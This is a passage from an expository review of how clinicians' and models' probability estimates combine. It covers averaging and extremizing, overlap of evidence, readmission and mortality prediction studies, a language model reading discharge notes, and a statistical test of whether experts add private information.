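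Averaging also helps when both estimates rest on the same information. If two doctors read the same chart and one happens to estimate the patient's risk a little too high and the other a little too low, averaging removes some of the noise. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) starts from the observation that the average of several judges' estimates is generally better than the separate estimates. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* used 68 monthly data series from a forecasting competition and found that, for combining judgmental forecasts, a calculated average was far better than a person's own unsystematic way of merging them.

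### Why averages are often too cautious

Satopää and colleagues object that averaging is right only if the forecasters differ because of noise. If they differ because each has information that the other lacks, the average is too close to 50%, even when each forecast is perfectly calibrated. Forecasters already corrected for this by extremizing, which means moving the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, but they chose the size of the correction by trial and error. Satopää and colleagues worked out how large it should be from how much information the forecasters have and how much of it they share.

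In one model, many small pieces of evidence for and against an event add up to decide whether it happens, and each forecaster sees some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence, and both put the chance of the event at 70%. The combined estimate is 70% if they see exactly the same pieces, about 77% if half of what each one sees is shared, and about 92% if they have nothing in common.

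The correction should therefore be larger for experts who work separately and smaller for those who collaborate or use the same sources. Satopää and colleagues use this to explain a result from a forecasting tournament on world events. Extremizing usually improved the average of ordinary forecasters' estimates, but the average for the most accurate forecasters, who worked in teams, needed little or none. These forecasters knew a lot and had already shared most of it with each other. Satopää and colleagues also found that a version of their formula was more accurate than three kinds of simple average on 123 questions answered by 44 of these top forecasters. They present this as a demonstration, not a full test.

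When a hospital extremizes the average of two readmission estimates, it should move the average away from the base rate. The usual method moves it away from 50%, which would be a serious mistake here. The model of Satopää and colleagues assumes that the event is as likely as not before anyone sees any evidence, so an estimate above 50% is evidence for the event and an estimate below 50% is evidence against it. But if the readmission rate is 20%, an estimate of 40% is evidence that the patient will come back. Two estimates of 40% based on independent evidence should combine to 64%, whereas the usual method would give a figure below 40%.

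How much the choice of method matters depends on what the hospital does with the estimates. Averaging the logarithms of the two odds ranks patients in the same order as the rule for independent evidence, because both results increase with the product of the odds. The two methods therefore have the same C-statistic, and a hospital that sends nurses to the 50 patients at highest risk would choose the same 50 with either. But if it sends a nurse to everyone above a fixed risk, the number of visits depends on the method.

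*To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, by Budescu and Yu, distinguishes two ways to combine probabilities from several advisers: averaging them, and applying Bayes' rule as though the advisers were independent. When two calibrated estimates agree, averaging is right if all the evidence is shared, and the independent rule is right if none of it is. Neither method adjusts for partial overlap.

### No fixed rule works everywhere

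*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that combine forecasters' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction. It proves that any such rule will, in some situations, be right less often than the least accurate forecaster, unless the rule essentially always follows the same forecaster.

The case of the two 40% estimates illustrates why. The physician and the model would each predict that the patient won't return, because 40% is less than half. Suppose a hospital assumes their evidence is independent and so predicts a return whenever both estimates are 40%. If the evidence is independent, this rule is right for 64% of these patients, while the physician or the model alone would be right for 36%. If the evidence is shared, the rule is right for only 40%, while either one alone would be right for 60%. The rule makes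 the same prediction in both situations because it uses only the two estimates.

This result shows what can happen but not how often, and it applies to rules chosen without knowing how the two sets of estimates are related. A hospital that has recorded both estimates and the outcomes for several thousand patients knows something about that relationship and can choose a rule to suit it. But this knowledge comes from past patients. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes a similar point about complementarity, which can be measured only once the outcomes are known, so a clinician can't use it to decide whom to rely on for the current patient.

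Peng and colleagues identify one kind of collaboration that comes with a guarantee, in which one forecaster corrects only the other's obvious errors. This is close to Meehl's advice about the man with the broken leg. If the physician overrides the model only when he is nearly certain it is wrong, the overlap in the rest of their evidence hardly matters.

### When assistance makes the person worse

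Hospitals rarely use a formula to combine the two estimates. They show the physician the model's estimate and let him combine it with his own. Amin and colleagues study what happens when he does this badly. They show that, for squared error and some other common measures, the benefit of giving someone a model equals the model's marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. Someone who uses information perfectly never loses by getting more of it, because he can ignore what is useless. For anyone else, the penalty can be larger than the value, and then he would do better without the model's estimate.

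Amin and colleagues focus on a misuse called correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping sources as independent. The physician made this mistake when he ordered extra tests, saw the score rise to 22% and felt that this confirmed his worry. Amin and colleagues assume there are many small, equally informative cues about some quantity, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital. The person sees some of the cues, and so does the model. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has, so it is 0 when everything in the model's estimate is new to him and 1 when he already knows all of it.

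The strength of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Write *b* for the precision of what everyone knows in advance, *c* for the clinician's cues and *m* for the model's, and let *T* = *b* + *c* + *m*. The average squared error of a clinician working alone is 1/(*b* + *c*). For a clinician who sees the model's estimate and ignores the overlap, it is

1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*²

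The expression 1/*T* is the error he would have if the two sources were independent. The overlap causes the rest of his error, partly because the model adds less new information and partly because he counts the shared cues twice.

For example, let *b* and *c* both be 1, so the clinician alone has an average squared error of 0.500. In the two middle columns, the model is half as strong as the clinician (*m* = 0.5).

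| Overlap | Error if he uses the model correctly | Error if he ignores the overlap | Range of *m* in which the clinician with the model beats both alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.461 | 0.472 | up to 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.68 to 1.10 |
| 85% | 0.496 | 0.536 | none |

With an overlap of 45%, ignoring the overlap only slightly increases the clinician's error, and he still does better with the model than without it. With an overlap of 85%, the model could have reduced his error by only 0.004, and double counting adds 0.040, so he ends up about 7% worse than if he had never seen the model's estimate. He gives that estimate a weight of 20% in his final answer, when it should get about 6%.

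In this framework, when the overlap is below one half, more than half of what the model contributes is new, and even a clinician who ignores the overlap benefits from any model, however weak. Above one half, a weak model makes such a clinician less accurate, and the model helps only once its strength exceeds (*b* + *c*)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 for an overlap of 67%. If the overlap is higher still (more than 75% with these numbers), the clinician with the model is never more accurate than the better of the two alone, so the hospital should use only the more accurate one.

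If a clinician's information overlaps with the model's at all and the clinician keeps ignoring the overlap, a strong enough model does better alone than with the clinician. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if models keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. This conclusion depends heavily on the clinician ignoring the overlap. When the paper assumes instead that the clinician uses the model correctly, the model alone is never the best choice, because the clinician always has some cues that the model lacks. Under the same assumption, any given model adds less when the clinician is more expert.

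A stronger model doesn't necessarily overlap more with the clinician. If developers improve a model by drawing more cues from the same sources, the ratio of new cues to cues the clinician already has should stay roughly constant, so λ hardly changes. Amin and colleagues conclude that overlap depends mostly on the field where the model is used. But overlap can change if the model gets access to a new kind of data. This framework implies that letting a readmission model read physicians' notes, which include their opinions, could make its own predictions more accurate but make it less useful as an adviser to those physicians.

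The framework is theoretical and contains no data on how people behave. It assumes a clinician who knows exactly how reliable he and the model are, and whose only mistake is to ignore the overlap. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists ignored the correlation but also gave the AI's information too little weight, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. A clinician who double counts the shared evidence gives the model too much influence, and one who overrates himself gives it too little. The two mistakes may partly cancel, so someone who makes both could end up near the right weight. The thresholds in the table would then change, perhaps by a lot.

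### Giving the model the same weight every time

Amin and colleagues also assume that the overlap is the same in every case, but on a ward it varies from patient to patient. The physician may know something important about one patient that the model doesn't use, and nothing beyond the chart about the next. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue that people still tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's at a constant weight, as participants in their experiments did. This habit, which they call naïve advice weighting, leads people to follow the algorithm too closely when their private information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't.

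For each of two patients, the model estimates 14% and the physician estimates 30%. The physician always averages the two estimates, so he arrives at 22% for both.

The first patient is the woman with heart failure. Suppose this time that the physician reads her chart just as the model does, and without the news about her daughter would also have estimated 14%. He correctly judges that the news multiplies her odds of returning by about 2.6, so the best estimate is 30%. Averaging this with the model's 14% gives 22%, which is 8 points too low because it discounts news that the model doesn't use.

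The second patient is a man with the same score whose family situation is stable. The physician knows only what is in the chart. The physician estimates 30% because the man's failing kidneys alarm him, but the model already includes kidney function and, because it was fitted to thousands of discharges, weights it more accurately than he does. The best estimate is therefore the model's 14%. Averaging the two estimates again gives 22%, which here is 8 points too high.

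Changing the weight improves one patient's estimate only by making the other's worse. If the physician gives the model 90% of the weight, both patients get an estimate of 15.6%, which is close for the man but leaves out almost all of the effect of the daughter's move. If he gives it 10%, both get 28.4%, which is about right for the woman but twice the man's real risk.

The best constant weight depends on how common each kind of patient is. If one patient in ten is like the woman and nine are like the man, a weight of 90% on the model gives the smallest average squared error. A physician who learned from long experience how far to trust the model might well settle on that weight. His average accuracy would look good, but he would add almost nothing for the one patient in ten about whom he knows something useful. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone with a risk above 20%, no constant weight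 would lead a physician to send a nurse to the woman but not the man. A physician who weights the two estimates equally sends a nurse to both, and one who gives the model 90% sends a nurse to neither.

The physician could give his own judgment more weight when he is more confident in it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combines the judgments of people and machines this way, which consistently improved performance on image classification and on forecasts in neuroscience. For these two patients, the method would work only if the physician is more confident about the woman than about the man, and he may not be. Kidney failure is a serious illness that he has seen many times, and he could easily feel surer about what it means for the man than about what a daughter's move means for the woman.

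A better method than averaging is for the physician to adjust the model's estimate only for facts the model doesn't use. For the woman, he would start from the model's 14% and multiply her odds by 2.6 to account for the daughter's move. He has no such fact about the man, so he would leave that estimate at 14%. This method ignores any skill he has in reading a chart, which may be a loss where the model is poor. It also requires him to know which facts the model uses. If he doesn't know that it includes kidney function, he could reasonably raise the man's estimate because of his kidneys and so count them twice.

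## Clinicians and models predicting the same patients

A hospital can compare its clinicians with its model by recording both estimates of readmission risk for the same patients, then checking who is readmitted. Most comparisons of clinicians with formulas have given both the same facts. Only a few readmission studies have asked for predictions from the treating clinicians, who might know something the model didn't use.

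### Judges and formulas with the same facts

Meehl's 1954 book began the long dispute over whether clinicians or formulas predict better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguished the two methods by how they combine a given set of data about a person. In the clinical method, people use their judgment, thinking informally about the case and sometimes discussing it with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a formal procedure, such as an equation.

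This definition does not specify who collects the data. Grove and Meehl's examples of data include an interviewer's ratings, so a formula can use a clinician's impressions. Suppose a ward physician rates from 1 to 5 how well each patient will manage at home, and an equation determines how much the rating counts. This method is mechanical, although one of its inputs is a judgment.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones on questions of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and had no substantial advantage in the rest.

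In a comparison that fits Grove and Meehl's definition, clinicians have no private information, so the comparison measures how much accuracy they lose by weighing the facts in their heads. Later reviewers of this research concluded that people collect information well but combine it poorly. If so, the models' average advantage of 10% is weak evidence about a physician who has learned that a patient's daughter is moving away, because people are good at collecting facts like that.

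### The Dallas study

In September and October 2017, a member of Nguyen and colleagues' research team visited the medical and cardiology wards of the public hospital in Dallas and asked clinicians about each of their patients who might go home that day. For each patient, the clinician rated the risk of readmission within 30 days on a five-point scale, rated their confidence in that answer on another, and chose the most likely reason for a return: medical, social, or mental health and substance abuse. The clinicians didn't know the model's estimate or which predictors it used.

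The survey covered 1,183 hospitalizations and 106 clinicians. Half of the clinicians were senior (attending) physicians and nearly all the rest were doctors in training. If several members of a team answered, the researchers used the most senior member's answer. They later calculated the model's score from each patient's record and looked for readmissions at the Dallas hospital and at 80 hospitals within 100 miles. They found that 246 patients (20.8%) were readmitted.

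The clinicians and the model each had a C-statistic of 0.66, but they made very different errors when the researchers divided the patients into high and low risk. The patient numbers in this table were calculated from the published percentages and are approximate.

| Estimate | Patients called high-risk | Returning patients caught | High-risk patients who came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 305 | 108 of 246 (43.9%) | 35.4% |
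| Model | 660 | 185 of 246 (75.2%) | 28.5% |
| Both combined | 473 | 161 of 246 (65.5%) | 34.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that clinicians were better at predicting who would stay out of hospital and the model was better at predicting who would return, but much of this difference comes from the cutoffs. For clinicians, "high risk" meant a rating of 4 or 5, which they gave to about a quarter of patients. For the model, it meant the top two of five risk bands. The bands were set so that the top two held 40% of an earlier group of patients, but they held about 56% of the patients in this study. If a clinician's rating of 3 had also counted as high risk, the clinicians would have caught more of the returning patients and raised more false alarms.

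Even so, the clinicians and the model often disagreed about which patients were at risk. Of the 246 patients who came back, both flagged 85, the model alone flagged 100, the clinicians alone flagged 23, and neither flagged 38. Private information could explain some of the 23 that only clinicians flagged. For example, a clinician may have known that a patient whose record suggested low risk had nobody at home.

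The clinicians and the model gave the same label, high or low, to 57% of all patients. With the other published figures, we can use this to roughly estimate how many patients in each group came back.

| Clinician | Model | Patients | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 230 | 37% |
| High | Low | 75 | 30% |
| Low | High | 435 | 23% |
| Low | Low | 440 | 9% |

Among patients to whom the model gave the same label, those the clinicians rated as high-risk came back more often. The clinicians' ratings therefore contained information that the model's label did not. Some of that information may have been in the model's full score, which distinguishes between patients with the same label.

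In the first row, a high rating from a clinician was 2.1 times as common among patients who returned as among those who didn't, and a high score from the model was 1.5 times as common. If the clinicians' and the model's evidence were independent given the outcome, we could multiply the base-rate odds of 0.26 by both ratios, and about 45% of the patients whom both flagged would have returned. About 37% did, which suggests that the clinicians and the model shared some of their evidence.

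### How the combined model worked

Nguyen and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the model's score with the clinician's rating on the five-point scale. Logistic regression gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The model's 24 variables entered only through its score, so the regression could not change their weights relative to each other. It also gave the clinician's rating the same weight for every patient, whether or not the clinician knew something special about that patient. In Grove and Meehl's terms, this is a mechanical method with a human judgment as one of its inputs.

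The combined model had a C-statistic of 0.70 (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.74), significantly higher than the clinicians or the model alone. It caught 161 of the returning patients, with roughly 310 false alarms. If the hospital had instead used that model's label for a random 40% or so of its patients and the clinician's label for the rest, it would have had about as many false alarms but caught only about 140 of the returning patients.

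Nguyen and colleagues report no test of the combined model on new patients. They appear to have chosen its weights and measured its accuracy on the same 1,183 hospitalizations, which usually makes a model look better than it is. The original model had no such advantage, because it came from an earlier study. The exaggeration is probably small, since the regression estimated at most five weights from data that included 246 readmissions.

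A bigger doubt is whether the weights would suit another hospital. The study covered one hospital for about a month. The patients were 54 years old on average, and more than half had charity coverage, paid for themselves or had another arrangement outside the main insurance programmes. The weight on the clinician's rating also depends on how these clinicians used the scale. If clinicians elsewhere rated most patients 4, the same weight would overstate the risk for many of them.

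### What the clinicians added

The combined model's advantage could come from facts that only the clinicians knew, from better use of facts in the record, or from unrelated errors cancelling out. The clinicians predicted no better than the model in the 296 cases where they expected a non-medical cause of readmission. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that doctors may not think about social and behavioural risks when they predict readmission, because medical training has only recently begun to cover these risks.

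The clinicians' ratings were still useful for these 296 cases. The combined model had a C-statistic of 0.74, higher than that of the clinicians or the model alone. Like the nurse whose forecasts of length of stay were less accurate than the model's, the clinicians could improve the combined estimate without being more accurate than the model.

When clinicians were confident, both they and the model had a C-statistic of 0.70. When they were less confident, theirs was 0.59 and the model's was 0.62. If their confidence had come from private information, they should have done better than the model when they were confident. But the model, which did not use their confidence, improved about as much as they did, so confidence probably marked patients who were easier for anyone to predict. If so, giving a clinician's estimate more weight when he is confident would do little to identify the patients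 he has private information about.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital without a working model could add a single question about risk to its record system and arrange extra care for the patients whom doctors rate as high risk. In their data, this would have missed 56% of the patients who came back. A hospital with a model and more staff could combine doctors' ratings with the model's predictions and help more people.

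### Smaller readmission studies

Other readmission studies have had mixed results on whether clinicians predict better than a score, but most of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. Two of the studies in the table used the four-item LACE index.

| Study | Patients or stays | Clinicians' C-statistic | Score's C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaudeen and colleagues (2011) | about 160 | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.56 |
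| Miller and colleagues (2018) | 359 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.62 (LACE) |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2021) | 1,183 | 0.66 | 0.66 (24 variables) |
| Walji and colleagues (2021) | 217 | 0.57 | 0.65 (LACE) |

Allaudeen and colleagues compared doctors, nurses and case managers with the older Probability of Readmission score, and neither the staff nor the score predicted readmission much better than guessing.

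Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, surveyed attending physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and nurses at a referral hospital. Of their 359 patients, 78 were readmitted. The C-statistic was 0.69 for attendings, 0.64 for residents, 0.63 for nurses and 0.62 for the LACE index. No clinician group differed significantly from LACE, and the confidence interval for attendings ran from 0.60 to 0.78.

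Miller and colleagues also tested whether LACE improved on the clinicians' own estimates. They report that it did so for residents but not for attendings or nurses, and suggest that such tools help less experienced clinicians. But their figures don't show much difference between the groups. After allowing for the clinician's estimate, each extra point on LACE multiplied the odds of readmission by 1.10 for residents, 1.08 for attendings and 1.10 for nurses. The confidence interval started at 1.02 for residents and 0.99 for the other two groups, so only the residents' result was statistically significant, and the others narrowly missed. About a third of the nurses' estimates were also missing, which made it harder to get a significant result for them.

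Their survey also asked clinicians to tick each patient's risk factors, including some that a record would rarely show. Patients whom attendings thought unlikely to follow their treatment had 1.8 times the odds of readmission. Those whom attendings thought had poor social support had no clearly higher risk, which fits the Dallas result that clinicians gained no advantage in cases with a social problem. But attendings ticked poor social support for only 52 patients, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

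Walji, McIsaac and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, studied family doctors in Toronto, who may have known their patients for years. The doctors read each patient's hospital discharge summary and rated the risk of readmission as low, medium or high. LACE ranked patients better than the doctors did (0.65 against 0.57), although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08) because only 32 patients were readmitted. The doctors said familiarity with the patient was one of the main influences on their ratings. Walji and colleagues suggest that knowing a patient over time may not improve a doctor's estimate.

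The family doctors also lacked information that LACE used, because hospitals in Ontario don't reliably tell them about emergency visits. Patients with at least one emergency visit in the previous six months came back 18.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% of the others. LACE might therefore have been a good addition to the doctors' judgment, but Walji and colleagues didn't test the two together.

The rating scales also affect these comparisons. When two patients have the same rating, the C-statistic counts the pair as half right, so a coarse scale can hide some of a clinician's skill. The Toronto doctors chose from three answers and the Dallas clinicians from five, while LACE has about twenty possible scores. Miller and colleagues let clinicians choose any number from 0 to 100, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured the clinicians over LACE. The scales could explain part of the gap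 between 0.57 in Toronto and 0.69 in their study.

The wider scale also made it possible to check calibration. The attendings' estimates averaged about 35%, but only 22% of the patients had a recorded readmission. Miller and colleagues could not see readmissions to hospitals outside their group, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

### Predicting death

Clinicians and models usually rank patients more accurately by risk of death than by risk of readmission. In 2006, Sinuff and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and found that, in the first 24 hours after admission, intensive care physicians distinguished patients who would die from those who would survive better than scoring systems did. One of those studies suggested that the doctors' advantage was in patients at very high or very low risk, while the scores did better for patients in between.

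The timing of the estimates may have helped the doctors. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, point out that doctors who make an estimate within a day of admission may already have seen how the patient responds to treatment. Doctors also decide how long to continue treatment, which can make their own predictions of death come true.

To avoid this head start, Cox and colleagues asked for predictions within three hours of admission to a Dutch intensive care unit. A student, a nurse and a physician each independently predicted whether the patient would survive the hospital stay. Of the 827 patients, 178 died. The physicians' C-statistic was 0.68, the nurses' 0.62 and the students' 0.61. Counting how many of the three predicted death gave 0.70, a small gain over the physicians alone, probably because the three had seen the same patient at the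 same time. Any two of them agreed on about nine patients in ten.

Cox and colleagues did not compare these predictions with a score. They cite an earlier study by Detsky and colleagues of 303 critically ill patients, in which physicians' and nurses' estimates significantly improved existing prediction models.

Three studies outside intensive care compared clinicians with scores, and the clinicians had different information in each. The Danish row below gives the result for nurses.

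| Study | What only the clinician had | What only the score had | Clinicians' C-statistic | Score's C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brabrand and colleagues (Denmark) | History, medicines, appearance | Nothing | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Faisal and colleagues (England) | History, examination, heart tracing | Nothing | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Rahmatinejad and colleagues (Iran) | History, examination | Blood tests | 0.68 | 0.74 |

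Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014), in *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, had the first nurse and first physician who saw each new patient estimate the patient's percentage chance of dying in hospital. The nursing staff's estimates had a C-statistic of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the physicians' and 0.78 for the Worthing score, which uses only vital signs and level of consciousness. The differences between each group and the score could have been due to chance. The nursing staff had about twice as many years of experience as the physicians and worked only in that unit, which may explain why they did so well.

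Adding the Worthing score to the staff's predictions improved them very little, which is unsurprising because the score uses the vital signs that the nurse had just recorded. Brabrand and colleagues then tried a second score, which uses age, sex, type of admission and seven blood measurements. Adding it to the nurses' predictions significantly improved a measure of how far apart the estimates are for patients who die and patients who survive. The nurses had made their predictions without waiting for the blood results, so the second score included information they lacked.

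Both results fit the theory about overlap. But Brabrand and colleagues' study included few deaths, and they found no such improvement for the physicians, who had assessed far fewer patients.

Nurses and physicians predicted best when they agreed. When their estimates were within five percentage points of each other, the C-statistic was 0.90, compared with 0.73 when they were further apart. Two opinions may not always be this accurate, since most patients in the unit had a very low risk of dying, and two people can easily agree about those patients.

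*A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* (Faisal, Khatoon and colleagues, 2019) came closest to testing whether extra information helps a clinician. It compared consultants (senior doctors) at a hospital in York with a computerised score that uses age, sex, vital signs and seven blood tests. The consultants had all of this information and also knew the patient's history, had examined the patient and could see any tests that were ready, such as a heart tracing. For the 300 patients with complete blood results, the C-statistic was 0.72 for the consultants and 0.75 for the score, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.28).

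Someone who used the extra facts perfectly should rank patients at least as well as the score. The consultants may have learned little of predictive value from the history and examination, or they may have learned something but lost the benefit by weighing the other facts inconsistently. Faisal and colleagues did not combine the consultants' estimates with the score, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If adding them improved the score's predictions, the estimates must have contained something useful, and if it didn't, the first explanation would be more likely.

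The consultants' estimates were closer than the score's to the overall death rate, a difference the C-statistic doesn't measure. About 32% of all the patients in the study died, while the consultants' estimates averaged about 16% and the score's about 10%, so both were much too low. The score's developers had built it from a general hospital population in which 5% of patients died, but these were elderly people whom other staff had already selected for admission. The consultants knew what kind of ward they were on. This kind of private information applies to every patient, so it improves calibration without changing the ranking.

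The score did better than the consultants at a cutoff of 10%. Both identified just under 60% of the deaths among patients with complete blood results, but the score wrongly flagged 17% of the survivors and the consultants 30%.

In the study from Iran, *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, Rahmatinejad, Peiravi and colleagues (2023) asked five senior emergency residents to estimate the risk of death for 2,205 patients after the first examination, before any laboratory tests or scans. The residents' C-statistic was 0.68, not significantly different from the 0.70 of a simple score based only on clinical signs. A fuller score that also used laboratory results, which the residents did not have, had a C-statistic of 0.74 and was significantly better than both.

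The fuller score's advantage over the residents therefore doesn't show that it would have ranked patients better than doctors who had seen the same results. Rahmatinejad and colleagues suggest that the laboratory values may explain its lead. A model can help a doctor by using test results he hasn't seen or by weighing known facts more consistently, and only the second benefit would remain once he had seen the results.

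### Physicians who read only the notes

Some newer comparisons involve language models that read clinical notes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a model, NYUTron, on 7.25 million notes from a New York hospital system, then trained it to predict readmission from discharge summaries. To compare it with physicians, they gave six of them 20 discharge summaries, 11 from patients who had been readmitted within 30 days. The typical physician identified half of the 11, and NYUTron identified nine. Both wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who had not been readmitted.

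With only 20 cases, the gap between NYUTron and the typical physician amounts to three or four patients. More than half of the 20 patients had been readmitted, compared with about 11% across the hospital system, so a physician used to ordinary wards might well call too few of them high-risk.

This comparison did not test private information, because the physicians saw only the summaries that NYUTron read. A larger sample would not have changed that. Suppose the woman with heart failure had been one of the 20 patients. If her summary mentioned her daughter's move, the physicians and NYUTron could both have used it. Otherwise, only the ward physician would have known about the move, and the study did not include his prediction.

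Jiang and colleagues measured how well physicians and a language model weigh the same text, in a modern version of the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled. They assumed that the record's text contains all clinically useful data and the reasoning behind medical decisions, an assumption that leaves no room for private information.

Jiang and colleagues also tested NYUTron on 29,286 discharges between January and April 2022, without acting on its predictions. Its C-statistic was 0.79, well above the 0.66 that both the clinicians and the model achieved in Dallas. But the patients were different, and planned returns may have made NYUTron's task easier. Six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had correctly predicted and judged that only 61 were unplanned. NYUTron's average predicted risk was 82% for the planned returns and 32% for the unplanned ones. A planned return is easy to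 predict when the discharge summary includes when the patient is due back for treatment, and a hospital gains nothing by trying to prevent it.

About one in five of the patients NYUTron flagged were readmitted within 30 days. If 61% of those readmissions were unplanned, as in the reviewed cases, about one flagged patient in eight had an unplanned readmission. To catch 82% of all readmissions, NYUTron had to flag about 45% of discharged patients.

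During this trial, NYUTron processed each discharge note as soon as the treating physician signed it. That would have been a good time to ask the physician for his own estimate, as Nguyen and colleagues did in Dallas. With that one question, the hospitals could have collected thousands of estimates from doctors who had met the patients, along with the model's estimate and the outcome for each patient.

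## Statistical tests of whether experts add information

In Dallas, the clinicians and the model ranked patients equally well. Neither that result nor a clear win for either side could show whether the clinicians knew something the model didn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an invented forecasting problem. The outcome is the sum of a recorded fact, an unrecorded fact and chance. The recorded fact can take any value from −2 to 2, and the unrecorded one any value from −1 to 1. The algorithm sees only the recorded fact but uses it perfectly. The expert sees both facts but counts each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, then adds random error of his own.

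The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Correcting the scale of the expert's forecasts reduces his error only to 1.92. A second expert, who cannot see the unrecorded fact, forecasts from the sign of the recorded one with the same random error. His average squared error is also 2.67, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two experts, even though only the first can improve the algorithm. Removing the part of the first expert's forecast that comes from the recorded fact and adding a quarter of the rest to the algorithm's forecast reduces the algorithm's error from 1.33 to 1.21.

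### Swapping predictions between similar patients

Alur and colleagues propose a test that compares pairs of patients with the same recorded facts. Suppose a physician admits one patient in a pair and sends the other home. If he knows only what is in the record, the difference between his decisions must be noise. (As an example of noise, the paper cites a finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.) He was then equally likely to have made the opposite decisions, so swapping them should not, on average, make him less accurate. If he knew something relevant about either patient, a swap will usually make his decisions worse.

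The test has four steps:

1. Pair the two patients whose recorded facts are most alike, then the next two, and so on up to a chosen number of pairs.
2. Calculate the expert's error on these patients, for example the number of wrong decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then calculate the error again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000, and count how often the shuffled predictions beat the real ones, settling each tie by another coin toss.

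If the shuffled predictions rarely win, the expert was probably using something outside the recorded facts. With yes-or-no decisions, a pair affects the result only if the expert treated the two patients differently and their outcomes also differed. If the expert was right in five of six such pairs, the shuffled predictions win about 6% of the time, which is weak evidence that the expert used unrecorded information.

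The patients in a pair must be very similar. Otherwise the expert may have told them apart just by reading the record. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases, each described by three numbers, and an expert with no private information. When they paired every case, however poor the match, the test wrongly credited the expert with private information every time. They also give a limit on the risk of a false alarm:

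α + [1 − (1 − ε)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1)

Here α is the threshold for the p-value, *L* is the number of pairs and *K* is the number of shuffles. The term ε measures how far the worst pair is from a fair coin toss. It is 0 if the two records are identical, and 0.001 if the chance that the expert's two decisions fell one way round is 50.1% instead of 50%. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 could raise a 5% false-alarm rate by as much as 9.5 percentage points. The researchers show that this extra risk vanishes in large samples if experts treat patients with similar records similarly, apart from what they know privately. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that no such test works in every situation, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

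Close matches are also hard to find when the record contains hundreds of variables. In that case, an analyst could fit one model with the expert's prediction and one without it, and compare them on new patients.

A positive result means that no model using the same inputs, however sophisticated, could reproduce everything the expert contributes. The information the model lacks may still be elsewhere in the record, where a model with more inputs could use it. The result also doesn't show how much the expert adds or for which patients. A negative result is weaker evidence, particularly in a small study. In another simulation, the test needed 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about 60% of pairs. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right in about 75% of pairs for the same chance. The test also misses anything the expert knows but doesn't act on.

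### Bleeding patients in the emergency department

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding from the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians must decide whether to admit these patients, often without knowing the cause of the bleeding. They can estimate the risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which has nine inputs: urea nitrogen and haemoglobin (both from blood tests), blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. Scores run from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and a physician can ask about them, but the score does not include them.

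The researchers counted three adverse outcomes: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and, for patients sent home, a return with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had at least one. They then treated each decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome and compared the physicians with simple rules.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
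|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

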